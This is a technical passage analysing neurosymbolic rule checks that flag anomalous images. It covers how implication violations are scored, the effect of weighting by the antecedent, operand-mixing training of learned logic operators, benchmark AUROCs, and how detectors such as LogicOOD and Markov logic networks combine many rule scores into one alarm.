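One remedy is to leave out the cases to which a rule does not apply. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) provides "guarded" quantifiers, which restrict a statement about all objects to those that meet a yes/no condition. With "is a raven" as the condition, the average for the second set falls from 0.999 to 0. *NeSySpec* (2026), a system for auditing engineering specifications, uses the availability of evidence as the condition, so it excludes a constraint whose evidence is missing instead of counting it as satisfied. But a guard requires a yes/no condition, and a concept detector outputs only a probability.

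### The violation score and the extra weight

If the antecedent has probability a and the consequent has probability b, the independence formulas give a violation score of a(1 − b). This score already accounts for vacuous truth because it can never exceed a. If a bicycle photograph gets 0.02 for "stop sign", its violation score is at most 0.02, even if the detectors give "red" and "octagonal" a probability of 0.

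Ascárate and colleagues add a weight:

g(a) = max(0, a − t)/(1 − t)

weighted score = g(a) × (1 − satisfaction probability)

The weight is 0 when the antecedent probability a is at or below a threshold t, where 0 ≤ t < 1, and rises linearly to 1 at a = 1. With t = 0.5, for example, a = 0.75 gives a weight of 0.5, and a = 0.95 gives 0.9. With t = 0, the weight equals a.

Combined with the independence formulas, this counts the antecedent twice. At t = 0 the weighted score is

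a × a(1 − b) = a²(1 − b)

which is no longer the probability that the image breaks the rule. For the blue stop sign, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.09, the difference is small, since the score falls only from 0.86 to 0.82. For the bicycle it falls from 0.02 to 0.0004.

That second reduction can be useful when there are many rules. Suppose a system has a separate yes/no detector for each of the 43 sign types, and 42 of them give 0.02 for types that are not in the image. If the consequents of those 42 rules are absent too, the unweighted scores add up to 0.84, almost as much as the blue stop sign's real violation. The weighted scores add up to 0.017. (A classifier whose probabilities sum to 1 across the sign types doesn't have this problem to the same degree. If it gives "stop sign" 0.95, the other 42 types share the remaining 0.05.)

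### How the weight can reverse a ranking

The weight matters most when the antecedent is uncertain. For example, a half-hidden sign might have a 0.5 probability of being a stop sign, although the visible part is clearly blue. Another sign, photographed at dusk, might have a 0.9 probability of being a stop sign, although the detectors cannot determine whether it is a red octagon.

| Sign | a | b | Unweighted, a(1 − b) | Weighted, a²(1 − b) |
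|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half hidden | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| At dusk | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Adding the weight makes the sign at dusk look more suspicious than the half-hidden sign, reversing their unweighted order. At t = 0, such a reversal happens whenever the ratio of the larger unweighted score to the smaller is less than the inverse ratio of the corresponding antecedents. Here the score ratio is 0.50/0.45, or about 1.1, and the inverse antecedent ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

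If the probabilities are accurate, the reversal is a mistake. The half-hidden sign is certainly not a red octagon, so it breaks the rule if and only if it is a stop sign, which has a probability of 0.5. The sign at dusk can break the rule only if it is not a red octagon, which also has a probability of 0.5. It therefore cannot be more likely to break the rule than the half-hidden sign, however the concepts depend on each other. Ranking images by the probability of a violation also gives the most correct alarms, on average, for any fixed number of alarms.

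But the probabilities may not be accurate. Suppose only the stop-sign detector was trained with a weight of 9 on positive examples. Its outputs of 0.5 and 0.9 then correspond to true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The correct violation scores are 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for the half-hidden sign and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the sign at dusk, so the weighted ranking is right. But squaring a is only a rough correction, and recalibrating the detector would fix the error itself.

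People may also want the reversal when each alarm requires follow-up. If a road crew has to inspect every reported stop sign, its manager may prefer reports about objects that are almost certainly stop signs, even if that means missing some violations.

Weighting by the antecedent would make other monitors worse. In Schwalbe and colleagues' body-part monitor, suppose the probe gives "arm" a probability of 0.5 and the pedestrian detector finds nobody. The monitor is meant to catch this kind of error. The weighted score would rank this image below one in which the probe gives "arm" 0.9 and the pedestrian detector gives "person" 0.5, though a car is more likely to brake for the second pedestrian.

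### Equivalent rules with different scores

Weighting by the antecedent makes the score depend on which of two equivalent forms of a rule is used. "Stop sign implies red and octagon" means the same as its contrapositive, "not (red and octagon) implies not stop sign", and under the independence formulas both have the plain violation score a(1 − b). But the antecedent of the contrapositive has probability 1 − b, so its weighted score at t = 0 is a(1 − b)². The half-hidden sign then scores 0.50 and the sign at dusk 0.23, which puts the two signs back in their original order.

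The published algorithm weights only implications, so it leaves a third version, "not a stop sign, or red and octagon", unweighted. It also leaves rules of the form "(A implies B) and (B implies C)" unweighted, because their top-level operator is "and". A compiler that rewrites rules into an equivalent form could therefore change which images raise an alarm. Engineers who use the weight should first settle the form of each rule, making the antecedent the condition under which the rule applies.

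### Why learned operators need the weight more

Ascárate and colleagues designed their method for operators that are small neural networks, which compute the satisfaction probability from image features, instead of fixed formulas. In the formula a(1 − b), the factor a keeps the violation score small when the antecedent is unlikely, but nothing in a network's structure guarantees this.

Suppose a learned operator gives the bicycle photograph a satisfaction probability of 0.70 for the stop-sign rule. The violation score is then 0.30, although the image has nothing to do with stop signs. The stop-sign detector's output for the photograph is 0.02, and multiplying by this weight lowers the violation score to 0.006. The weight keeps the violation score from exceeding the antecedent's probability, a limit already built into the independence formulas.

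The weight is again redundant if the operator is accurate. An accurate operator gives the bicycle a satisfaction probability near 1, so the violation score already reflects how likely the antecedent is, and multiplying by a counts that likelihood twice. Training a network to estimate only how likely the consequent is to be missing when the antecedent is present, and then multiplying its output by a once, would avoid this.

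### Other ways to score the same images

Fuzzy logic has many versions of "implies". According to *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a function counts as one if it matches the truth table at 0 and 1, never increases as the antecedent rises, and never decreases as the consequent rises. Subtracting the function's value from 1 gives a number that can serve as a violation score. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen list the formulas behind five of the rows below. "Conditional" is the probability that the consequent is absent given that the antecedent is present, which equals 1 − b if the two are independent.

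| Score | Formula | Half hidden (0.5, 0) | At dusk (0.9, 0.5) | Bicycle (0.02, 0) | Blue stop sign (0.95, 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a(1 − b) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Product with weight, t = 0 | a²(1 − b) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.0004 | 0.82 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a − b) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Kleene-Dienes | min(a, 1 − b) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Gödel | 0 if a ≤ b, otherwise 1 − b | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
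| Goguen | 0 if a ≤ b, otherwise 1 − b/a | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Conditional | 1 − b | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

All seven scores equal 1 − b when a = 1. They differ only in how they account for uncertainty about the antecedent, so their values are nearly the same for the blue stop sign but very different for the bicycle.

The Łukasiewicz score is the lowest probability of a violation compatible with a and b, and the Kleene-Dienes score is the highest. The sign at dusk therefore breaks the rule with a probability between 0.40 and 0.50. The Łukasiewicz score is exact if the consequent can be true only when the antecedent is true, as in the rule that if a sphere and a cube collide, they collide in the first half of the video.

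*NASP-T* (2025), which presents a classifier for aviation safety reports, uses the Łukasiewicz score as a training penalty. It also multiplies the score by a weight, but each rule's weight is the same for every report. For example, "engine failure implies emergency landing" has a weight of 0.85 because that is how often it holds in the data. A system could use both this weight, which measures how reliable the rule is, and g(a), which measures how likely the rule is to apply to a particular input.

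The Gödel score is a poor choice for an alarm. It gives the bicycle the highest possible score because its antecedent probability of 0.02 is greater than its consequent probability of 0. The score also jumps from 0.99 to 0 if a stays at 0.02 and b rises from 0.01 to 0.03, and no concept detector can reliably tell those two values of b apart. The Goguen score changes more smoothly but also gives the bicycle 1.00.

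### The probability of an implication and conditional probability

People who say "if it's a stop sign, it's red" usually mean that stop signs are red, and they would test the claim by looking at stop signs. This corresponds to the conditional probability P(B given A), which rule mining estimates as a rule's confidence. The implication used in rule checking, which logicians call the material implication, has a different probability because it also counts all the cases without A as successes:

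P(A implies B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B given A))

Whether or not A and B are independent, the probability of the implication "if A then B" is never below the conditional probability of B given A, and the gap grows as A becomes rarer. One of the loose CLEVRER rules fails in 1,015 of the 2,056 validation videos to which it applies, so its conditional probability is 51%. But the full validation set has at least 4,837 videos, so the implication holds in at least 79% of them.

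Ascárate and colleagues sensibly use the conditional probability to mine rules and the material implication to score images. A rule should be adopted based on how often it holds where it applies, since counting vacuous cases would hide its exceptions. The decision to flag an image should also depend on whether the rule applies to it.

If q is the probability that B is absent given A, the possible scores are q, aq and a²q. The score q does not account for doubt about the antecedent and would flag the bicycle. The score aq is the probability of a violation. The score a²q is the weighted score at t = 0 when the satisfaction probability is exact, and using it requires some further justification, such as an inflated antecedent probability.

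### When the antecedent is missed

Because the rule is weighted by a, it cannot flag an image when the detector misses the antecedent, even if the consequent is clearly missing. This is especially a problem when the anomaly itself makes the antecedent harder to recognize. For example, blue paint may well lower the classifier's probability for "stop sign". The next table keeps the probability of "red and octagon" at 0.09 and lowers only the probability of "stop sign".

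| Probability of "stop sign" | Unweighted | Weighted, t = 0 | Weighted, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the unweighted score still catches the sign at 0.60, while both weighted scores miss it. Lowering the alarm threshold can recover some of these cases, but not those at or below t, where the weighted score is exactly 0 for every image. A painted stop sign at 0.40 therefore gets the same score as a bicycle. A positive t has this drawback, but it also removes all the small scores from rules that probably don't apply.

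The right t also depends on the detector's calibration. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowered the blue sign's stop-sign probability from 0.95 to 0.81. With t = 0.5, this reduces the rule's weight from 0.90 to 0.62, although the image and the ranking of the detector's outputs did not change.

A similar failure can occur in training. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains that a model can satisfy an implication by always denying its antecedent.

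The weight is unreliable when the antecedent detector is weak. One VidOR rule has "adult" as its antecedent, and the detector for "adult" had an AUROC of 0.483, slightly worse than guessing. Multiplying by its output would add noise to the score, and the learned operator reached only 0.529 on that rule without the weight. For such rules, improving the detector or dropping the rule would make more sense than adjusting t.

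### No separate test of the weight

Ascárate and colleagues do not compare scores with and without the weight. They mention the weight when they describe the rules for Open Images, but their evaluation protocol computes each rule's AUROC from the unweighted value of one minus the satisfaction probability. The default threshold is 0, so the weight does not normally create a blind zone even where the program applies it. The reported improvement of learned operators over the independence formulas is therefore evidence for the operators, not the weighting.

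They also suggest that the weight helps when mined rules unfairly flag legitimate but underrepresented cases, though they add that it is not a complete fix. The weight can help when the antecedent is doubtful, but it doesn't help with bearded women, who break the rule "not male implies no beard". A good detector gives "not male" a probability near 1 for them, so the weight is also near 1.

Researchers could test the weighting directly with little computation and no retraining. The program already computes the antecedent probability and the satisfaction probability for every image, so they would only need to calculate each rule's AUROC with several values of t and without the weight. The independence formulas and the learned operators should be tested separately, because the formulas already include the antecedent in the satisfaction probability and the learned operators may not.

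## Learning the logical operators when violations are missing from the training data

The independence formulas use only the concept probabilities, not the other information the encoder extracts from an image. Ascárate and colleagues replace each formula with a learned operator, a small neural network that works on the image's features. Training such a network normally requires examples of broken rules, and a monitor's training data may contain none. They create the missing examples by combining the features of two different images. This is operand mixing, which they call chimera training.

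### A small network at every operator node

The stop-sign rule needs one network for "red and octagon" and another for the implication above it. Each network takes a feature vector for each of its inputs, followed by a negation flag, which is 1 if the edge is negated and 0 if not. With the default of 256 features, an operator with two inputs receives 2 × 257 = 514 numbers. It computes a new vector h, also with 256 entries, and then a truth probability

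t = σ(w·h + β)

where σ is the sigmoid function and w and β are learned. The next operator up the graph receives h. At the root, t is the satisfaction probability.

All the concepts at the bottom of the graph start with the same vector, the encoder's features for the whole image. The operator for "red and octagon" therefore has to learn to extract color from the first copy and shape from the second. This calculation does not use the concept probabilities, which Ascárate and colleagues consider an advantage when those probabilities are noisy. The drawback is that the operator is specific to "red and octagon" and would be useless for "chair and table".

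Training goes up the graph one level at a time. The program uses binary cross-entropy to train the lowest operators to match the truth values computed from the image labels. It then freezes them and trains the next level on the vectors they produce. By default, each level gets two passes through the data.

### Why ordinary images are not enough

Suppose every stop sign in the training set is a red octagon. The target for the implication "if it is a stop sign, it is red and octagonal" is then "true" for every image. An operator that always outputs 1 achieves zero loss, even though it will also output 1 for a blue stop sign.

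Ascárate and colleagues removed the images that break a rule and trained the operators on the rest. The mean AUROC was 0.500 on all three datasets, because the operators gave practically every image the same score. This result follows almost directly from the setup, but the researchers argue that it is less trivial than it looks, since operators trained the same way on simple pictures of digits retained some signal.

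### Mixing operands from two images

Take a batch of two photographs, a normal stop sign and a Keep Right sign, which is a blue circle. Neither breaks the rule. For each operator, the program takes the left input's features from one photograph and the right input's features from the other. Each input keeps the true label of its own photograph, and applying the logical operator to those labels gives the target:

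| Operator | Left input | Right input | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | "red", from the stop sign: true | "octagon", from Keep Right: false | false |
| and | "red", from Keep Right: false | "octagon", from the stop sign: true | false |
| implies | "stop sign", from the stop sign: true | "red and octagon", from Keep Right: false | **false** |
| implies | "stop sign", from Keep Right: false | "red and octagon", from the stop sign: true | true |

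The bold entry is the violation missing from the training data. The operator receives the features of a stop sign and the features of something that is not a red octagon, so producing the example doesn't require altering a real sign.

Two photographs are too few in practice because the "and" operator never gets a true target in this example. The default batch has 64 images, so a pair can combine features from two different stop signs, which gives "and" a true target. The method also allows unmixed examples, but the main results come from operators trained only on mixed pairs.

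Mixing changes how often each combination occurs. About 0.5% of the VidOR training videos break the rule "baby seat implies baby" by showing a baby seat but no baby. In a random pair of videos, the left one has a baby seat 3.4% of the time and the right one lacks a baby 85% of the time, so about 2.9% of pairs break the rule, or nearly two pairs per batch.

For "and", mixing can have the opposite effect, because it separates concepts that usually occur together. Among the 835 validation videos, a child is next to a toy in 56 and a toy is in front of a child in 45. Both could be true in as many as 5.4% of the videos, but would be true in only about 0.4% of random pairs.

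### Two tests on handwritten digits

Some combinations of labels cannot occur in any real image. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every picture has exactly one label, so "1 and 7" is always false. Mixing a picture of a 1 with a picture of a 7 creates an example where it is true. Ascárate and colleagues applied the operator learned from such mixtures to unmixed 7s, and those whose strokes resemble a 1 scored highest.

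They also trained an operator for the contradiction "A if and only if not A", where A is a statement such as "this digit is a 7". If the left input comes from a 7 and the right input from a 3, "A" and "not A" are both true, so the contradiction is true too. They then ranked the test images of a single digit by the operator's output. The top ten looked more distorted than the bottom ten, and the order looked cleaner than without mixing.

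They present this as a qualitative check, with no measurement. It also conflicts with their own criterion for success, which was that the output should stay near zero for every image, however the digit is drawn. If the output ranks images by distortion, it does depend on how the digit is drawn. The ranking may help find odd images, but it isn't evidence that the operator has learned logic.

### Results on 77 rules

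The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting images or videos that break a rule. The "One network per rule" version has no graph and uses a single network to predict whether the whole rule is true. The last column counts the rules on which the learned operators beat the independence formulas.

| Dataset | Rules | Independence formulas | Learned operators | One network per rule | Rules improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
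| CLEVRER | 26 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.829 | 23 |
| Open Images | 16 | 0.821 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 14 |
| VidOR | 35 | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.708 | 33 |

Both learned versions used mixing here, and both scored 0.500 without it. Over three training runs, the means typically varied by about 0.01.

The gains on some rules are large. AUROC rose from 0.765 to 0.989 on "land vehicle implies bicycle and car", and from 0.561 to 0.895 on a CLEVRER rule that chains two implications about a brown sphere's collisions.

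The gain on "baby seat implies baby", from 0.157 to 0.849, is harder to interpret. A score of 0.157 means the formulas ranked the videos largely in the wrong order, and reversing their ranking would have given 0.843. One possible reason is that a video of an empty baby seat looks like a video of a baby. The "baby" detector would then give a high probability, which would lower the violation score of the videos that break the rule. The formulas were worse than guessing on 17 of the 35 VidOR rules.

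Learning the operators lowered the AUROC on two rules. On "vehicle implies land vehicle", it fell from 0.837 to 0.798, though the labels for this rule are unreliable because many vehicles lack the label "vehicle". The list of individual Open Images results omits the other rule, but its AUROC, calculated from the averages, fell from about 0.73 to about 0.68.

The largest drop in AUROC on VidOR, from 0.797 to 0.659, was on the rule that if an adult speaks to another adult, one is next to the other. The three drops on CLEVRER were all on simple implications.

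### What an operator can learn from mixed pairs

Ascárate and colleagues attribute the gains to dependencies between concepts, which the independence formulas do not account for. The training method makes this explanation doubtful for simple implications.

Suppose an operator for "A implies B" receives A's features from image i and B's features from image j. The target is false only if i has A and j lacks B. Because the program pairs the images without regard to their content, the probability of a false target is

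P(A given image i) × (1 − P(B given image j))

Cross-entropy is lowest when the operator's output equals the share of true targets among similar inputs, which is one minus this product. When the monitor is in use, both inputs come from the same image. With a and b as the probabilities of A and B in that image, the output is then

1 − a(1 − b) = 1 − a + ab

This is the independence formula again. The independence assumption comes from pairing unrelated images in the training data, not from the network's structure. An ideal operator for a simple implication would therefore reproduce the formula, with the best values of a and b that the features allow. A real operator may deviate from it, particularly because it never received the same image in both positions during training.

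Mixing can teach the operator the wrong violation score. One example is the rule that if a sphere and a cube collide, they collide in the first half of the video. If a is the score for a collision and b is the score for a collision in the first half, the correct violation score is a − b. The operator instead learns to compute a(1 − b), because mixing pairs videos that have an early collision with videos that have no collision.

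Better estimates of a and b could explain much of the improvement instead. By default, each concept detector is a single linear layer on top of the encoder, trained together with it for three passes through the data. The operators are nonlinear networks that then learn from the same labels and features. They raised the mean AUROC from 0.84 to 0.89 on the ten simple CLEVRER rules about a sphere hitting an object of a given color. Better concept estimates alone might produce that gain.

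Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training a small nonlinear network for each concept, putting its probabilities into the independence formulas, and comparing the result with the learned operators. The paper does not include this comparison.

Rules with several operators allow more dependencies between concepts to be learned. In "A implies (B and C)", the root operator takes A from one image and "B and C" from another. Because B and C come from the same image, and the root's target depends on whether that image actually has both, the root can learn how B and C depend on each other, but not how either depends on A. This is consistent with the results on CLEVRER, where rules with several operators gained 0.137 and simple implications gained 0.049. But simple implications gained more on Open Images (0.089 compared with 0.054) and VidOR (0.246 compared with 0.204).

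### What the graph adds

With mixing, one network per rule does almost as well as the full graph, with differences of 0.004 on CLEVRER, 0.006 on Open Images and 0.016 on VidOR. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from mixing rather than from training the graph level by level.

The comparison is a weaker test of the graph than it appears. Of the 77 rules, 52 are simple implications between two concepts. Their graphs have only one operator, so the two designs are nearly the same. The other 25 rules have several operators:

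| Dataset | Rules with several operators | Full graph | One network per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 10 | 0.844 | 0.827 |
| Open Images | 5 | 0.874 | 0.880 |
| VidOR | 10 | 0.731 | 0.715 |

The graph does slightly better on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. All of these rules have only two levels of operators, so the results provide little evidence about longer ones. Ascárate and colleagues speculate that their method will degrade less than others on long rules because every level has its own targets.

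The graph is still useful because it gives a truth probability for each part of a rule, so an engineer can see whether "red and octagon" failed or only the implication as a whole. It also lets the program reuse trained operators in other rules.

Reuse is safe only if the features still mean the same thing. Retraining the encoder might move the information about color to different entries of the vector, and an old operator would then produce nonsense without any error message. The program therefore stores each operator under a key that records:

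- the exact subformula, including its negations and the order of inputs to an implication;
- the operator's network design and the number of features;
- a fingerprint computed from the encoder's weights.

It loads a stored operator only if the whole key matches. A different negation produces a different key, so the negation flags are the same in all of an operator's training examples. The operator therefore can't learn anything from the flags and has to learn the effect of a negation from the targets.

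A new combination also needs new training. A program with operators for "red and octagon" and for the full stop-sign rule still has none for "stop sign implies octagon". Ascárate and colleagues suggest training one very large rule that contains every rule of interest, after which the program can evaluate any part of it. This takes longer to train and requires knowing in advance which rules will matter.

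### Scores that need only the antecedent

The test labels come from applying the rules to the human annotations, so no person judged whether an image was abnormal. This is a reasonable way to measure rule checking, but a high AUROC on an implication does not show that the operator checked both halves.

Most tree images violate the rule "tree implies palm tree", so a detector that only recognizes trees will find nearly all the violations. The table compares results on three such rules with the antecedent detector's AUROC for its own concept, which should be close to that detector's AUROC on the rule.

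| Rule | Share of antecedent images that violate it | Independence formulas | Learned operators | Antecedent detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree implies palm tree | 97% | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.932 |
| building implies skyscraper | 97% | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.906 |
| building implies tower | 92% | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.906 |

On these rules, the learned operators did about as well as flagging every tree or building as a violation. The formulas did worse than that baseline, probably because any tree slightly raises the detector's palm tree score, which lowers the violation score of ordinary trees.

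The same shortcut works for rules with few violations if the antecedent is rare. Suppose 28 of 835 videos have a baby seat and 4 of those have no baby. A perfect baby-seat detector that ignores babies would rank the 4 violations the same as the other 24 baby-seat videos and above all the remaining videos. Its AUROC would be 1 − ½ × 24/831, or about 0.99. To find out whether an operator checks the consequent, one would have to measure AUROC only among images that have the antecedent.

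### Few violations and weak detectors in VidOR

The VidOR results rest on very few violations. The validation set has 28 videos with a baby seat, and if the rule holds as often as it does in the training videos, only about 4 of them break it. The same estimate gives between 3 and 33 violations for each of the 25 simple VidOR rules. With 4 violations among 835 videos, the AUROC of random scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The reported variation of 0.01 comes from repeated training runs on the same videos, so it doesn't include this source of error. The average over 35 rules is more reliable than any single result, though many of the rules share concepts and videos.

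An AUROC of 0.849 would also be less useful in practice than it sounds, because a violating video would rank below about 125 normal ones on average.

The concept detectors on VidOR had a mean average precision of 0.057. Average precision summarizes what fraction of a detector's positive answers are correct across all cutoffs, and random guessing scores roughly the share of videos that contain the concept. The "baby seat" detector scored 0.071, about twice the 0.034 expected from guessing, while the "adult" detector scored 0.716, slightly below the expected 0.727.

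Part of the weakness comes from the encoder, which averages the features of eight frames from each video and so discards their order. A video played backward has practically the same average, so "child moves toward adult" and "child moves away from adult" are very hard to tell apart. The experiments on the other datasets use the same scripts with minimal changes. If the CLEVRER version also averages frames, it would have similar trouble detecting whether a collision happened in the first half of a video.

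The learned operators use these same features, so they cannot recover the lost order. Their higher scores suggest that the features held more information than the linear detectors extracted.

### Missing baselines and inconsistent operators

Ascárate and colleagues misleadingly call the version without mixing a "semantic-loss" baseline. The name comes from a published method that penalizes a network during training when its outputs are likely to break a rule, but the baseline has no such penalty. It is their own system trained on unmixed normal images, which they consider the cleanest and fairest comparison. Its score of 0.500 shows that the operators need counterexamples, but not how well the published method would perform.

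They also leave out ordinary supervised training on real violations, on the grounds that a monitor's designers usually have no such examples. That is fair for the intended use, but many of the test rules are so loose that the datasets contain many violations. A classifier trained on these would have shown how much performance mixing loses by not using real violations.

It is also unclear how fully the experiments excluded rule-breaking images. The published algorithm can filter them out when it builds unmixed pairs, but not when it builds mixed ones. A rule-breaking image can therefore supply half of a mixed pair and help train the encoder. A stricter test would remove these images before any training.

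Learned operators need not obey the laws of logic. "Not (red and octagon)" means the same as "not red or not octagon", but the program trains separate networks for the two and may get 0.9 from one and 0.7 from the other. An operator for "red and octagon" may also output 0.3 for an image in which "red" has a probability of 0.1, although a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. The independence formulas make neither mistake in these cases. A program could count the learned operators' contradictions on test images without labels, but the paper reports no such check.

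Ascárate and colleagues claim only that their system detects inconsistency with a chosen set of rules and concepts. They warn that it inherits errors from its detectors and biases from its annotations and mined rules. They advise against using it for consequential decisions until somebody has validated the rules, concepts, calibration and error rates in the setting where it will run.

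## Combining many rule scores into one alarm

A monitor with 43 rules produces 43 violation scores for every image and needs a method for combining them into one alarm. Ascárate and colleagues report AUROCs for individual rules and average them afterward, so their results do not measure how well a merged score works. Kirchheim and colleagues, and later Kirchheim and Ortmeier, tested complete detectors that merge the rules and add a conventional OOD score.

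### Maximum, mean and other ways to merge scores

The first of three example images clearly breaks one of five rules, with a violation score of 0.86, and scores 0 on the other four. The second is blurry and scores 0.30 on all five. The third breaks one rule as clearly as the first, but in a system with 43 rules.

| Method | One clear violation, 5 rules | Blurry image, 5 rules | One clear violation, 43 rules |
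|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any score exceeds 0.5 | reject | accept | reject |
| Maximum violation | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Mean violation | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1 − geometric mean of satisfaction | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1 − product of satisfaction | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The maximum violation score is one minus the lowest satisfaction probability. It depends only on the rule with the highest violation score, so one unreliable rule can make it unreliable. If a weak detector gives one rule a violation score of 0.7 on many ordinary images, the alarm threshold has to be above 0.7 for every rule to prevent frequent false alarms. A separate threshold for each rule avoids this.

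The mean ranks the blurry image above the clear violation, and with 43 rules the violation barely changes the mean. Averaging only over the rules whose antecedents are present would help. The geometric mean is more sensitive to a single bad rule. If one satisfaction probability is 0, the geometric mean is 0, no matter how many other rules hold.

The last row is the probability that at least one rule fails if failures are independent. Small scores accumulate, so 43 rules with scores of only 0.05 each would give 0.89.

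A weighted sum lets engineers give reliable rules more influence. They can choose the weights by hand or fit them to data. Fitting the weights to separate normal images from violations requires examples of violations, which the engineers may not have. Markov logic networks avoid this problem because engineers can fit their weights to normal images alone.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose each of 43 rules misfires on 1% of normal images, independently of the others. An image passes all of them with probability 0.99⁴³ ≈ 0.65, so a monitor that rejects any image that breaks a rule flags about 35% of normal images. With 243 rules, the number of requirements in the ROAD-R driving dataset, it would flag 91%.

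For the total false-alarm rate to stay at 1%, each of the 43 rules could misfire on only 0.023% of normal images, or about one in 4,300. Measuring such a low rate takes many thousands of images. Requiring two violations before raising an alarm would cut the total false-alarm rate from 35% to about 7%, but the monitor would miss every image that breaks only one rule, such as the blue stop sign.

Misfires are rarely independent. If each of the 43 rules misfires on 1% of normal images, the total false alarm rate is 1% when the same images trigger every rule and 43% when no image triggers more than one. On the German traffic signs, each rule applies to only one type of sign, a small share of the images, so an image can break at most one rule and the other 42 hold vacuously. The total is therefore 43% if each rule misfires on 1% of all normal images, but only 1% if each misfires on 1% of the signs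 of its own type.

### Strict rules plus confidence

LogicOOD, by Kirchheim and colleagues, gives each image an outlier score, where higher means more suspicious. If the detected concepts break any rule, the image gets the highest possible score. Otherwise, LogicOOD averages the highest probability from each concept detector and reverses the sign.

Suppose the detectors for type, color and shape are 97%, 90% and 95% confident in their answers for an ordinary stop sign. The answers agree with the rules, so the score is −0.94. The detectors might also answer "stop sign", "red" and "octagon" for a picture of fabric, but with confidences of 50%, 60% and 90%, which gives −0.67. With a threshold of −0.70, LogicOOD accepts the sign and rejects the fabric. It also rejects a blue stop sign, however confident the detectors are, because the color breaks the rules.

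At any threshold, LogicOOD flags every image that breaks a rule and every image with low average confidence. Hakim, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *ANSR-DT*, get a similar effect for industrial sensor data by taking the maximum of a neural network's anomaly score and a rule engine's score. They prove that, at the same threshold, the combined score catches at least as many anomalies as the better of the two scores and raises no more false alarms than the sum of the false alarms from each.

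Adding a rule to the strict check can never turn a rejected input into an accepted one. The same is true of LogicOOD as long as the threshold stays fixed, because a new rule doesn't change the average confidence.

Adding a concept detector carries no such guarantee, because its confidence counts toward the average. If a fourth detector is 99% confident about the fabric, the score falls from −0.67 to −0.75, and LogicOOD accepts the picture. Engineers could also undo the guarantee by loosening the confidence threshold to compensate for a new rule's false alarms.

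The table gives AUROCs, times 100, for separating normal images from images in unrelated datasets. "Ensemble" is the average confidence without any rules. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, taking the spread of each feature into account. ViM is another feature-based detector.

| Detector | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
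| Yes/no rule check | 86.08 | 73.90 | 74.55 |
| Ensemble | 99.77 | 95.89 | 98.19 |
| LogicOOD | 99.85 | 92.19 | 98.51 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.70 | 98.18 | 99.86 |
| ViM | 96.96 | 99.59 | 99.94 |

Adding strict rules to the ensemble slightly improved results on signs and fruit but worsened them on primates. Conventional feature-based detectors beat LogicOOD on fruit and primates.

We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how often the rule check was wrong. If m is the share of foreign images that pass the rules and f is the share of normal images that fail them, the yes/no check's AUROC implies that m + f is 0.28 for traffic signs and 0.52 for primates. In LogicOOD, a normal image that fails the rules ties with every foreign image that fails and ranks as more anomalous than every foreign image that passes. This lowers AUROC by f(1 + m)/2, which cannot exceed the gap between LogicOOD's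 AUROC and 1.

For traffic signs, the shortfall is only 0.0015, so the rules rejected at most about 0.2% of normal signs, far below the 35% calculated above. The rules were weaker at rejecting foreign images, about 28% of which passed.

For primates, the same reasoning shows that f is at most 11%, and the 3.7-point loss compared with the ensemble shows that it is at least 5%. The check therefore rejected between 5% and 11% of normal primate images, many of them misclassified, while passing more than 40% of the foreign ones. LogicOOD rejects those normal images at every confidence threshold, so no threshold can bring its false-alarm rate below f.

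Kirchheim and colleagues also trained an extra detector on example outliers and required every image to pass it. This raised LogicOOD's score on primates to 94.35, still below that of the ensemble, which was trained without outliers.

### Weighted rules in a Markov logic network

Strict rejection treats a rule with many exceptions the same as a traffic regulation. Kirchheim and Ortmeier replace it with a Markov logic network, in which every rule i has a weight wᵢ. For a combination of concepts z, let φᵢ(z) be 1 if z satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The network gives z the probability

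P(z) = exp(Σ wᵢφᵢ(z)) / Z

where Z adds up the numerator over all possible combinations so that the probabilities sum to 1. Breaking a rule divides the probability by e^w. The stop-sign rule had a weight of about 4.89, so a stop sign that isn't a red octagon is 133 times less probable than one that is.

Since Z is the same for every image, the detector can leave it out. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the rule score

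R = −Σ wᵢφᵢ(z)

An image that satisfies every rule gets a score of minus the sum of all the weights. Breaking the stop-sign rule raises the score by 4.89, while breaking a rule with a negative weight lowers it.

Training starts every weight at −1 and adjusts them to make the normal images as probable as possible. If no normal image breaks a rule, a higher weight always improves the fit, so the final value depends on when training stops. The weights are therefore poor estimates of how often a rule fails. Of the 40 possible combinations of color and shape for a stop sign, 39 are wrong. If each wrong combination is 133 times less probable than the right one, the predicted share of stop signs that break the rule is 39/(133 + 39), or 23%, although hardly any do.

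### Why the sign of the rule score matters

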